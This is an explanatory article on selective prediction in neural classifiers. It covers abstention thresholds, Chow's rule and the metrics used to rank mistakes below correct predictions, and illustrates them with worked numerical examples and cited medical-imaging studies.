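# Selective prediction and failure prediction in neural classifiers

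## How a classifier decides whether to answer

A neural classifier is a network that sorts inputs, such as images, into a fixed set of classes. By default, it returns a class for every input, even when it does little better than guessing. Selective prediction lets the system abstain. It computes a confidence score for each input and answers only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the input goes to a person or another system, a step called deferral. Failure prediction, or misclassification detection, is the narrower problem of finding a score that is higher for correct predictions than for mistakes.

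Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, tested a model that sorts brain scans into four classes. The model misclassified 34 of 1,000 test images, an error rate of 3.40%. Alshamlan then withheld every prediction whose top class had a probability below 0.6, or whose probabilities were spread too widely over the classes. This rule withheld 18 predictions, 12 of which were wrong. In a clinic, those 18 images would go to a radiologist. Of the remaining 982 predictions, 22 were wrong, or 2.24%. Withholding 18 predictions at random would on average have left the error rate unchanged, and withholding 18 wrong ones would have lowered it to 1.63%, so the rule achieved about two thirds of the largest reduction possible with 18 referrals. Alshamlan calls the finding exploratory, partly because no record survives of which images were used to choose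 the thresholds.

A similar arrangement has already run at scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed a system in German breast-cancer screening that tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal. Radiologists still read the tagged examinations, but spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with no tag. In the group where radiologists used the software, 20 of the 154,891 women whose examinations were tagged normal turned out to have cancer. The software would have missed these cancers if it had answered alone on those examinations.

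### From logits to a threshold

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard baseline confidence score. For example, if four classes have logits 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 4.95, 1.65 and 1, which sum to 14.99, so the probabilities are 0.49, 0.33, 0.11 and 0.07. The MSP is 0.49, and a system with a threshold of 0.6 would abstain. If the first logit were 3.0 instead, the MSP would rise to 0.73 and the system would answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of networks'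 high confidence in wrong answers to how steeply the exponential grows.

A selective classifier consists of a classifier $f$, a confidence score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$. It returns $f(x)$ when $s(x) \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Two numbers describe its behaviour, and both go back to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Coverage is the fraction of inputs on which it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

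$$\phi = P\big(s(X) \ge \tau\big), \qquad R = \frac{P\big(f(X) \ne Y \text{ and } s(X) \ge \tau\big)}{\phi}$$

Here $Y$ is the true class. In the brain-scan case coverage was 0.982 and selective risk 2.24%.

Raising the threshold never increases coverage, but it lowers selective risk only if the classifier is wrong more often on the inputs it rejects than on those it keeps. In a simulation of skin-lesion triage, *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* reports an accuracy of 92.4% with no referrals, 95.1% when the least certain tenth of the images goes to a dermatologist, and 98.2% when the least certain fifth does. These figures imply that the referred fifth contained about 81% of the model's mistakes, but also that the model had classified roughly seven in ten of the referred images correctly. Lowering the risk this way therefore requires the dermatologist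 to spend time on many images the model had right.

### Chow's rule

If the loss from each possible decision is known, the best threshold can be calculated exactly, a result that comes from early work on machine reading. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the recognition of badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The aim was to minimise the expected loss or, alternatively, the error rate for a given rejection rate. A second paper by Chow, in 1970, worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections, and the resulting rule is known as Chow's rule.

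Let a mistake cost 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention $c$. For an input $x$, write $p^*(x)$ for the true probability of its most probable class. The best available answer is that class, and it is wrong with probability $1 - p^*(x)$, which is therefore its expected cost. Abstaining costs $c$. So the system should answer when

$$1 - p^*(x) \le c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p^*(x) \ge 1 - c.$$

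The overall expected cost is the average of these costs over all inputs, so making the lower-cost choice on each input minimises it.

Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 and referring a scan to a doctor has a loss of 0.1, so $c = 0.1$ and the threshold is 0.9. If the scan's most probable class has a true probability of 0.93, answering has an expected loss of 0.07, which is less than 0.1, so the system answers. If that probability is 0.80, the expected loss of answering is 0.20, so the system abstains, even though its answer would be right 80% of the time. Every accepted input has at most a 10% chance of error, so the selective risk cannot exceed 10% and will usually be well below it. With four classes, abstaining is pointless if $c$ is 0.75 or more, because the most probable class always has a probability of at least 0.25.

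Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, restates Chow's 1970 argument in a way that shows what happens at the margin. Let the system tolerate an error probability of up to $t$. Let $r(t)$ be the rejection rate, and $e(t)$ the rate of accepted mistakes counted over all inputs. Raising $t$ slightly admits a thin layer of new inputs, each of which is wrong with probability almost exactly $t$, so $e'(t) = -t\,r'(t)$. Each newly admitted input adds $t$ in expected mistakes and saves $c$ in abstention, and it pays to go on until $t = c$. Integrating the same relation gives

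$$e(t) = \int_0^t r(u)\,du - t\,r(t),$$

which means that anyone who knew the true probabilities could work out the error rate from rejection rates alone, without a single labelled test image.

Costs are often hard to state. A hospital may find it easier to cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or to fix the number of scans its doctors can read and minimize the risk. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that these two versions and the cost version all lead to the same strategy, which is to predict the most probable class and accept inputs in order of increasing true error probability until the limit is reached. Inputs tied exactly at the boundary may need to be accepted or rejected at random. For a fixed classifier, too, any score that ranks inputs by their true error probability is enough to build the best rule, even if its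 numerical values have no meaning.

The true class probabilities $p^*$ are unknown in practice. A network's softmax outputs are estimates fitted to a finite training set, and the proof that Chow's rule is optimal doesn't hold when they replace $p^*$. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) illustrates the problem with two classes that overlap along a single measurement. Around the overlap, the estimated probability is too high for the first class and too low for the second. Chow's rule then accepts some predictions of the first class that it should reject, and rejects some predictions of the second class that it should accept. Raising the single threshold corrects the first error but worsens the second.

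To fix this, Fumera and colleagues used a separate threshold for each class. On satellite-type images of farmland with five kinds of ground cover, this gave higher accuracy than the single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they set the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy, which weakens the comparison. Five thresholds can all be set to the same value, so on those pixels they could always do at least as well as a single one. Their diagnosis of the problem does not depend on this experiment.

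### Risk, coverage and the softmax baseline

Chow's analysis assumes that the probabilities are fully known. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied what can be guaranteed when a learner has only a sample of labelled examples. They described the best achievable trade-off between risk and the share of inputs answered as a curve. Ordinary learning is at one end, where the classifier answers every input, whatever the resulting risk. What they called perfect learning is at the other end, where the classifier makes no mistakes and answers as many inputs as it can under that constraint.

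They solved the second extreme, zero risk, for noise-free problems, in which some rule in the allowed family is exactly right. Their classifier finds every rule in the family that fits all the training examples and answers only where all of those rules agree. The true rule is one of them, so any answer they share must be correct. No other strategy that guarantees zero risk can have higher coverage. For a finite family, the upper bound on the share of refused inputs shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. This bound can fail for infinite families. Even with linear classifiers, some distributions of inputs force any learner that guarantees zero risk to refuse every input.

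El-Yaniv and Wiener noted that their optimal rule does not come from the usual heuristic of putting a threshold on a soft score. Thresholding still remained the usual heuristic for neural networks, which was not unreasonable because image labels contain noise and nobody can enumerate all the networks that fit a training set.

Hendrycks and Gimpel then tested the simplest such score, the MSP, on trained image classifiers. They computed it for every test image and measured how often a random correct prediction scored higher than a random mistake. This probability is the failure AUROC, which is 50% for an uninformative score and 100% for a perfect ranking. It was 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (the same format with a hundred classes). The classifiers' error rates were 1.7%, 5.0% and 20.7%, so the ranking was worst for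 the classifier that made the most mistakes.

In the same experiments, the MSP was a poor estimate of probability. The digit classifier gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91%, which, if treated as a probability, is above the threshold of 0.9 that Chow's rule sets for $c = 0.1$. Yet the MSP still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to score even higher. The MSP became the baseline for later methods because it ranked inputs usefully even though its values were misleading.

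### Three tasks for one score

The literature uses the word "confidence" for at least three tasks. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines them separately. Failure prediction means ranking correct predictions above mistakes, on inputs that belong to the known classes. Calibration means that stated confidence matches frequency, so 80% of all predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means telling inputs of the known classes from inputs that belong to none of them. The noise experiment concerned OOD detection rather than the classifier's mistakes on digits.

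A small invented example shows how far these can come apart. A classifier sees 100 brain scans and gets 90 right. It also receives 20 knee scans that somebody filed in the wrong folder. Two scores are on offer:

| | 90 correct predictions | 10 mistakes | 20 knee scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Score B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated on the brain scans and separates every knee scan from them. It is useless for failure prediction, with an AUROC of 50%, because any threshold accepts either all 100 brain scans or none. Score B ranks the brain scans perfectly, and a threshold of 0.58 removes all ten mistakes. However, it is poorly calibrated, since predictions at 0.60 are always right and those at 0.55 are always wrong. With the same threshold, the system would also give a brain diagnosis for all 20 knee scans.

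High average confidence on wrong predictions does not by itself show that a classifier is badly calibrated. In the example, Score A is perfectly calibrated even though every mistake has a confidence of 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had an average MSP of 80%, and took this as a sign that the MSP is misleading when read as a probability. Their figure is often used as proof of overconfidence.

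How much calibration matters to a selective classifier depends on how its threshold is set. Chow's rule compares the score with $1 - c$, so the score must be an accurate probability that the prediction is correct. If the threshold is set from data, only the order of the scores matters. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which for 90% coverage computes the scores on held-out inputs and sets the threshold at their 10th percentile. Rescaling the scores without changing their order moves the threshold with them, so the classifier still answers the same inputs.

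### Overlapping classes and unfamiliar inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes ambiguity rejection as one reason for a classifier to abstain. For example, two tumour types may look the same on a brain scan, so the image does not settle the diagnosis. More training images of the same sort will not help, but a different measurement might. Ambiguity rejection also covers cases where the model is too simple to represent the true boundary between the classes. A richer model could fix this, but it would need more computation and be more likely to overfit.

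Overlap between classes also limits how well any score can work. If half the patients whose images look a certain way have one tumour and half have the other, the classifier will be wrong on half of them, and no score computed from the image can separate those errors from the correct answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) therefore counts this irreducible noise separately from ranking error, which is the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong inputs first.

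In novelty rejection, the classifier abstains because the input is unlike the training data. The causes Hendrickx and colleagues list are gaps in the training set, broken sensors, deliberately misleading inputs and gradual change in the data. More data can help here if it comes from the missing region. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that abstains on patients younger than those in its training set, whatever class the model would have predicted. This kind of check can run before the classifier, whereas ambiguity rejection requires the classifier's prediction.

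The MSP suits the first purpose better than the second. Softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so a network with four brain-scan classes must divide all the probability for a knee scan among those four, and one of them can get nearly all of it. Dalitz points out that adding a fifth class called "unknown" does not easily solve this, because the training data offer no way to estimate what unknown inputs look like.

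## Measuring how well mistakes are ranked below correct predictions

Researchers use several metrics to measure how well a confidence score ranks mistakes below correct predictions, and which of two scores is better can depend on the metric.

A small example shows where the metrics disagree. A classifier gets eight of ten predictions right, and three confidence scores each rank the predictions from most to least confident. The first score puts the two mistakes at ranks 2 and 10, the second at 5 and 7, and the third at 5 and 6. Accuracy is 80% in each case, so only the ranking differs.

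### Treating mistakes as something to detect

Failure AUROC compares every mistake with every correct prediction. It is the share of these pairs in which the correct prediction has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Two mistakes and eight correct predictions make 16 pairs. If the mistakes rank 2nd and 10th, one correct prediction ranks above the first mistake and all eight rank above the second, so failure AUROC is 9/16, or 0.5625. If they rank 5th and 7th, the counts are four and five, which also gives 9/16. If they rank 5th and 6th, the counts are four and four, which gives 0.50, the average for a random score.

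AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As the threshold falls, the classifier accepts a larger share of its correct predictions (the true positive rate) and of its mistakes (the false positive rate). The curve plots the first rate against the second, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) counts correct predictions as the positive cases, as here, while *ShiftGuard* (2026) counts mistakes. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect the next two metrics.

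The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is one point on the ROC curve. It is the share of mistakes the classifier accepts when the threshold is lowered just far enough to accept 95% of its correct predictions. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) defines the same quantity for separating familiar inputs from OOD ones. With only eight correct predictions, reaching 95% requires accepting all eight. In the 2–10 ranking, the threshold can stop at rank 9, which accepts one of the two mistakes, so FPR95 is 50%. In the other two rankings, it has to go down to rank 10, so FPR95 is 100%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few correct predictions with the lowest confidence.

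AUPR-Error counts mistakes as the positive cases, with predictions rejected in order from least to most confident. Precision is the share of rejected predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all mistakes rejected so far. AUPR-Error is the area under the precision-recall curve, which researchers usually compute by averaging the precision at each mistake. In the 2–10 ranking, the first rejected prediction is a mistake (precision 1/1) and the other mistake comes ninth (precision 2/9), for an average of 0.61. The 5–7 ranking gets 0.29 and the 5–6 ranking 0.27. A confidence score therefore does well on AUPR-Error if it gives its lowest values to mistakes, even when it ranks another mistake near the top.

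AUPR-Error also rises with the error rate. A random score has an AUPR-Error roughly equal to the error rate, which would be about 0.03 for Alshamlan's brain-scan classifier and 0.21 for the CIFAR-100 classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that a higher value can therefore come from better detection or from a worse classifier. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the metric is typically highest at the start of training, when the network makes the most mistakes.

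### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, built a metric directly from coverage and selective risk. Suppose the classifier answers only its $k$ most confident predictions out of $n$, and let $R_k$ be the error rate among them. Plotting $R_k$ against the coverage $k/n$ gives the risk-coverage curve, and AURC is its average height:

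$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

In the 2–10 ranking, the risks are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on to 1/9, then 2/10, which average 0.203. In the 5–7 ranking, the first four risks are zero and the rest are 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 2/10, which average 0.132. The 5–6 ranking averages 0.149, and lower is better. A random order has an expected risk of 0.2 at every coverage, so its AURC is 0.2 on average. By this metric, the 2–10 ranking is slightly worse than random despite a failure AUROC above 0.50, while the 5–6 ranking is clearly better than random with a failure AUROC of exactly 0.50.

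This happens because a confident mistake stays in the accepted set at almost every coverage, including the low ones where few correct predictions dilute it. A mistake at rank $t$ adds $1/k$ to every $R_k$ from $k = t$ onwards, so its total contribution to AURC is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{1}{k}.$$

With ten predictions, a mistake adds 0.293 to the AURC at rank 1, 0.193 at rank 2, 0.085 at rank 5 and 0.010 at rank 10. When the two mistakes are at ranks 2 and 10, almost all of the AURC comes from the one at rank 2.

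Which ranking is better in practice depends on the coverage. At 40% coverage, the 5–7 ranking has no mistakes among its four answers, while the 2–10 ranking has one, a selective risk of 25%. At 90% coverage, the 2–10 ranking is better, with a risk of 11% compared with 22%, so a clinic that refers one scan in ten would do better with it despite its worse AURC. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) note more generally in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* that two risk-coverage curves are not necessarily comparable unless one lies below the other throughout.

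AURC cannot reach zero if the classifier makes any mistakes, because at full coverage the selective risk is the overall error rate $r$. The lowest possible value comes from ranking every mistake last, which gives what researchers call the oracle curve. Geifman and colleagues showed that the area under it is approximately

$$\text{AURC}^* \approx r + (1-r)\ln(1-r),$$

and defined the excess, E-AURC, as AURC minus this minimum. Their CIFAR-100 classifier had a risk of about 0.29 at full coverage and 0.06 at half coverage. The minimum for that error rate was 0.04802 when summed exactly over 10,000 images, and 0.04800 by the formula. The approximation is poor for ten predictions, where the exact minimum is 0.031 and the formula gives 0.021. Subtracting 0.031 gives the three rankings E-AURCs of 0.172, 0.101 and 0.118, in the same order as before because they have the same accuracy.

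### Counting accepted mistakes over all inputs

Selective risk is the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong, so it is the right measure for a patient whose scan the system has already accepted. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue against averaging it over thresholds. They instead use the generalised risk, which is the chance that an input both gets a wrong answer and passes the threshold, counted over all inputs, including those the system rejects. This is the quantity $e(t)$ in Dalitz's account of Chow's rule. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage.

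AUGRC has a simple relation to accuracy and failure AUROC. Draw one prediction at random, and set the threshold at the score of a second prediction, also drawn at random. AUGRC is the probability that the first prediction is wrong and still passes. This can happen in two ways. Either the second prediction is correct and the mistake outranks it, which has probability $(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})$, or both predictions are wrong and the first has the higher score, which has probability $(1-\text{acc})^2/2$. So

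$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

For both the 2–10 and the 5–7 ranking this gives $0.4375 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2^2/2 = 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09$. For the 5–6 ranking it gives $0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10$. (The formula treats the curve as starting from zero coverage. Averaging only the ten coverages from 10% to 100% gives values 0.01 higher, a difference that vanishes on large test sets.)

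With accuracy fixed, AUROC and AUGRC depend only on the sum of the mistakes' ranks, where rank 1 is the most confident prediction. For example, a classifier with two mistakes gets the same score whether they rank 2nd and 10th or 5th and 7th, because both sums are 12. It scores worse if they rank 5th and 6th, because the sum is only 11.

| Mistakes at ranks | 2 and 10 | 5 and 7 | 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
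| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.50 |
| FPR95 (lower is better) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| AUPR-Error (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.203 | 0.132 | 0.149 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.172 | 0.101 | 0.118 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds. It should depend on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. It should improve whenever either one improves and the other stays fixed. It should measure ranking by how far the order is from the ideal one, as AUROC does. It should work with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities. It should also allow measures of error other than right or wrong, such as how well a predicted tumour outline overlaps the true one.

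In their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five. Failure AUROC ignores accuracy and works only with right-or-wrong errors. AURC and E-AURC can get worse when the ranking improves. In the example, both get worse when the mistakes move from ranks 5 and 6 to ranks 2 and 10, even though this raises failure AUROC.

This argument depends on AUROC being the right measure of ranking quality. A hospital that wanted automatic answers only for the 40% of scans on which the classifier is most confident could reasonably disagree, because it would prefer the 5–7 ranking to the 2–10 ranking, and AUGRC is the same for both. The theoretical case against AURC is therefore weaker than it appears from the list of requirements, and its importance depends largely on whether the difference between the two metrics matters with real data.

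Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, including house numbers, small photographs, wildlife-camera pictures and microscope images of tissue. They resampled each test set 500 times and ranked the scores once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three methods differed between the two metrics on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable under each metric in statistical tests, so chance differences between test images are unlikely to explain the changes. They had tuned some training settings separately for each metric, but the rankings also differed when they used the same settings for both.

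A comparison on CIFAR-10 shows the mechanism, using the abstention score of Deep Gamblers, a network trained with an option to abstain, and a score based on the entropy (the spread) of class probabilities averaged over many randomised runs of a network. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a higher failure AUROC, but a worse AURC. Of the 13 methods, Deep Gamblers ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while the entropy score ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC.

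Four of the 446 mistakes that Deep Gamblers made in this test produced the large early peaks in its risk-coverage curve. All four were among the most confident 27% of its predictions. This benchmark uses 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so a mistake on the most confident prediction adds roughly 0.0011 to AURC, a fifth of the 0.0054 that Jaeger and colleagues reported for Deep Gamblers. The same mistake adds about 0.0001 to AUGRC, or 2.5% of the method's total of 0.0044.

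Traub and colleagues examined the most confident mistakes of both methods and found images with ambiguous or wrong labels. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) had already reported the same problem in a search for confident errors. Some of these apparent mistakes may therefore be correct predictions. The best practical argument against AURC is that a handful of bad labels can decide which method appears better. Anyone who reports a difference in AURC should check the most confident mistakes first.

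### The case for AURC

AURC and E-AURC are still in use. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) used AURC for brain tumour classifiers, and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) used E-AURC for language models. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extended AURC to systems with two scores and two thresholds, for test sets that mix known classes with OOD inputs. The extended metric is the smallest area that any choice of the two thresholds can give, so it is never higher than ordinary AURC. It is an optimistic bound on the performance of a system whose thresholds are fixed in advance.

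AURC is the average error rate among accepted answers if every coverage is equally likely. Counting confident mistakes heavily also makes practical sense. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that deployed systems accept confident predictions automatically, so nobody checks these errors. A user who raises the threshold to be safe will still accept a mistake at rank 2. If the labels are reliable, that is a good reason to penalize it more than a mistake at rank 5.

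Unlike Traub and colleagues, who object to AURC, Rabanser and Papernot object to AUROC. They note that a higher AUROC does not always mean a larger area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which equals one minus AURC. Choosing methods by AUROC can therefore favour ones with lower selective accuracy.

### Comparing classifiers with different accuracies

The three rankings in the example use the same classifier. Many methods in this field also change the classifier, by adding loss terms or training it differently, which makes comparison harder. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) explains that each classifier makes its own mistakes, so the problem of detecting them differs from one classifier to another. A classifier that makes many easily detected mistakes can have a high AUROC.

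*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) demonstrated this with an artificial experiment that made a trained classifier's least confident correct predictions wrong without changing any scores. Accuracy fell, but AUROC rose. The same happens in the ten-prediction example if the correct prediction at rank 9 of the 2–10 ranking becomes a mistake. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but failure AUROC rises from 0.56 to 0.71 and AUPR-Error from 0.61 to 0.78. Even E-AURC improves, from 0.172 to 0.159. But AURC worsens from 0.203 to 0.224, and AUGRC from 0.09 to 0.105.

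Galil and colleagues reply that AUROC does not simply reward lower accuracy. It can rise in this experiment only if some correct prediction already ranked below a mistake. The prediction at rank 9, for example, was correct but ranked below the mistake at rank 2. Once it is made wrong, its low score is appropriate and the ranking is better. If the ranking had been perfect at the start, AUROC would have stayed at 1. The reply is correct, but someone choosing between two systems would still prefer the one without the extra mistake.

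Jaeger and colleagues found a case in which the method with the higher failure AUROC was the worse system overall. ConfidNet, an extra module trained to estimate whether a classifier is right, had beaten a simple baseline on failure AUROC in its original publication. The baseline averages the softmax outputs over many runs of a network with randomly disabled units, which also makes the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that ConfidNet had the higher AUROC (88.9% against 87.5%), but its accuracy was lower (73.3% against 75.5%) and its AURC, where lower is better, was higher (0.0727 against 0.0670). The baseline's higher accuracy outweighed ConfidNet's better ranking. In later results, the baseline also had the better (lower) AUGRC, at 0.0531 against 0.0575.

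High AUROC can also hide many unnecessary referrals when mistakes are rare. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that AUROC may then be close to 100% and barely change when a mistake is badly ranked. Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 predictions and has a failure AUROC of 0.95. The average mistake ranks above 5% of the 9,900 correct predictions, so a threshold just high enough to reject it would also reject about 495 correct predictions.

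These points favour metrics that include accuracy, but such metrics can hide a good ranking. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict stock prices. One is right 95% of the time and has the same confidence in every prediction. The other is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always higher when it is right. An investor could use the second model to make perfect decisions by acting only on its confident predictions. The first model's AURC is 0.05, while the formula for the lowest possible AURC gives the second about 0.23, so the second looks much worse. (Galil and colleagues calculate 0.12 for the second model, which is below that minimum but leads to the same conclusion.)

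Galil and colleagues found a similar pattern among 523 trained classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. EfficientNet-V2-XL had a higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. However, no threshold raised its selective accuracy above 95%, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. Only ViT-B/32-SAM is therefore usable if the task requires 95% accuracy. They recommend reporting the largest coverage at which a classifier meets the required accuracy, if that requirement is known, and using AUROC to compare rankings across networks. If only some coverages matter, one can average the risk over those alone.

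E-AURC was meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but it does so only for a perfect ranking. Galil and colleagues compared two models that give every prediction the same score and so cannot rank them. E-AURC was 0.318 for the model with 20% accuracy and 0.178 for the one with 80%. In general, a useless score has an E-AURC of about $-\text{acc}\cdot\ln(\text{acc})$. This is only 0.01 at 99% accuracy, so a very accurate classifier can have an E-AURC near zero even when its score is useless. Subtracting the minimum from AUGRC has a similar problem, because the result is $(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})$.

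*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which tests selective prediction on identifying molecules, rescales AURC instead:

$$\text{relative AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*}{r-\text{AURC}^*}$$

This metric is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 1 for a random one, whatever the classifier's accuracy. Traub and colleagues object to an earlier metric of this kind because rescaling doesn't change the heavy weight on confident mistakes.

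Shin and Kim use E-AURC as their main metric and describe it as comparable across networks of different accuracy, but the example of the two useless scores shows that it isn't. The error has little effect on their main comparison. Their method combines the MSP with a second score without changing the classifier's predictions, so each comparison with the MSP involves a single classifier with a fixed accuracy. The results are also similar under both metrics, with the method matching or improving on the MSP in 382 of 385 tests by E-AURC and in 379 by AUROC.

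In their usual form, all of these metrics treat every mistake as equally bad, so a missed tumour counts the same as a false alarm. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with their mistakes at the same ranks have the same AURC and E-AURC, even if one system's confident mistakes are far more harmful. The same holds for any metric computed only from the order of right and wrong answers, including failure AUROC and the usual AUGRC. Both AUGRC and AURC can instead weight each mistake by how harmful it is, although Traub and colleagues warn that this may make AURC even more sensitive to a few confident mistakes.

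### Estimating AURC from a limited sample

Published AURC values also depend on how researchers compute them. If many predictions share the same score, no threshold can separate them. Jaeger and colleagues found that the code of Geifman and colleagues still gave each tied prediction its own place in the order, which added random noise. The code published with ConfidNet set the risk to zero at all coverages too low for any threshold to reach, which unfairly favored scores with many ties at the top. *ShiftGuard* avoids the random noise by using the expected risk under a random order within each tied group.

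Ties can also come from rounding, since a computer with limited numerical precision may round many high softmax probabilities to exactly 1. For a vision transformer (a type of image network) on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of predictions at the default 32-bit precision. Switching to 64 bits, with the same network and images, lowered AURC from 0.0035 to 0.00095 and raised failure AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%, a larger change than many new methods achieve.

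*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) averages the curve from a coverage of $1/n$ instead of zero, which gives slightly higher AURC values. It also reports AURC separately for each of five test folds, to give a mean and a standard deviation. Pooling the folds can give a noticeably different value, because it mixes confidence values that have gone through different calibration steps. AURC values from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even for the same dataset.

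A test set is only a sample, so its AURC is an estimate of the value for all the inputs the classifier could meet. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out this underlying value. Let $G(x)$ be the fraction of all inputs with a confidence no higher than that of $x$, and let $\ell(x)$ be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Then

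$$\text{AURC} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln(1-G(x))\;\ell(x)\big].$$

A threshold that rejects the least confident fraction $t$ of inputs leaves a coverage of $1-t$, so each accepted mistake has weight $1/(1-t)$ in the selective risk. A mistake $x$ is accepted for every $t$ from 0 to $G(x)$, and integrating $1/(1-t)$ over that range gives the logarithm, $-\ln(1-G(x))$. These weights average 1 over all inputs, so AURC is the error rate with more weight on confident mistakes. A mistake at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6.

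With a finite sample of $n$ predictions, $G(x)$ has to be estimated from the ranks. Zhou and colleagues estimate the weight of prediction $i$ as $H_n - H_{n-r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its rank counted from the least confident and $H_n = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. This reproduces the usual AURC formula. For the most confident of ten predictions, the weight is 2.93, which divided by ten gives the 0.293 found earlier. They also tested a slightly lower estimate, $-\ln\big(1 - r_i/(n+1)\big)$.

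Both estimates are biased in small samples but converge to the true value, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. Increasing the test set from 100 to 10,000 images reduces this bound about sevenfold, whereas the error of an ordinary average would fall tenfold. The weights are least certain for the most confident predictions, which matter most. With 128 examples, the expected squared error of a weight is on the order of 0.01 at the median and 0.4 at the 99th percentile.

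Zhou and colleagues checked this by splitting test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples and comparing each batch's estimate with the AURC of the full test set. Their estimates approached the full value as the batches grew. Franc and colleagues had proposed SELE as a simpler lower bound on AURC. SELE stayed too low, and doubling it tended to give values that were too high.

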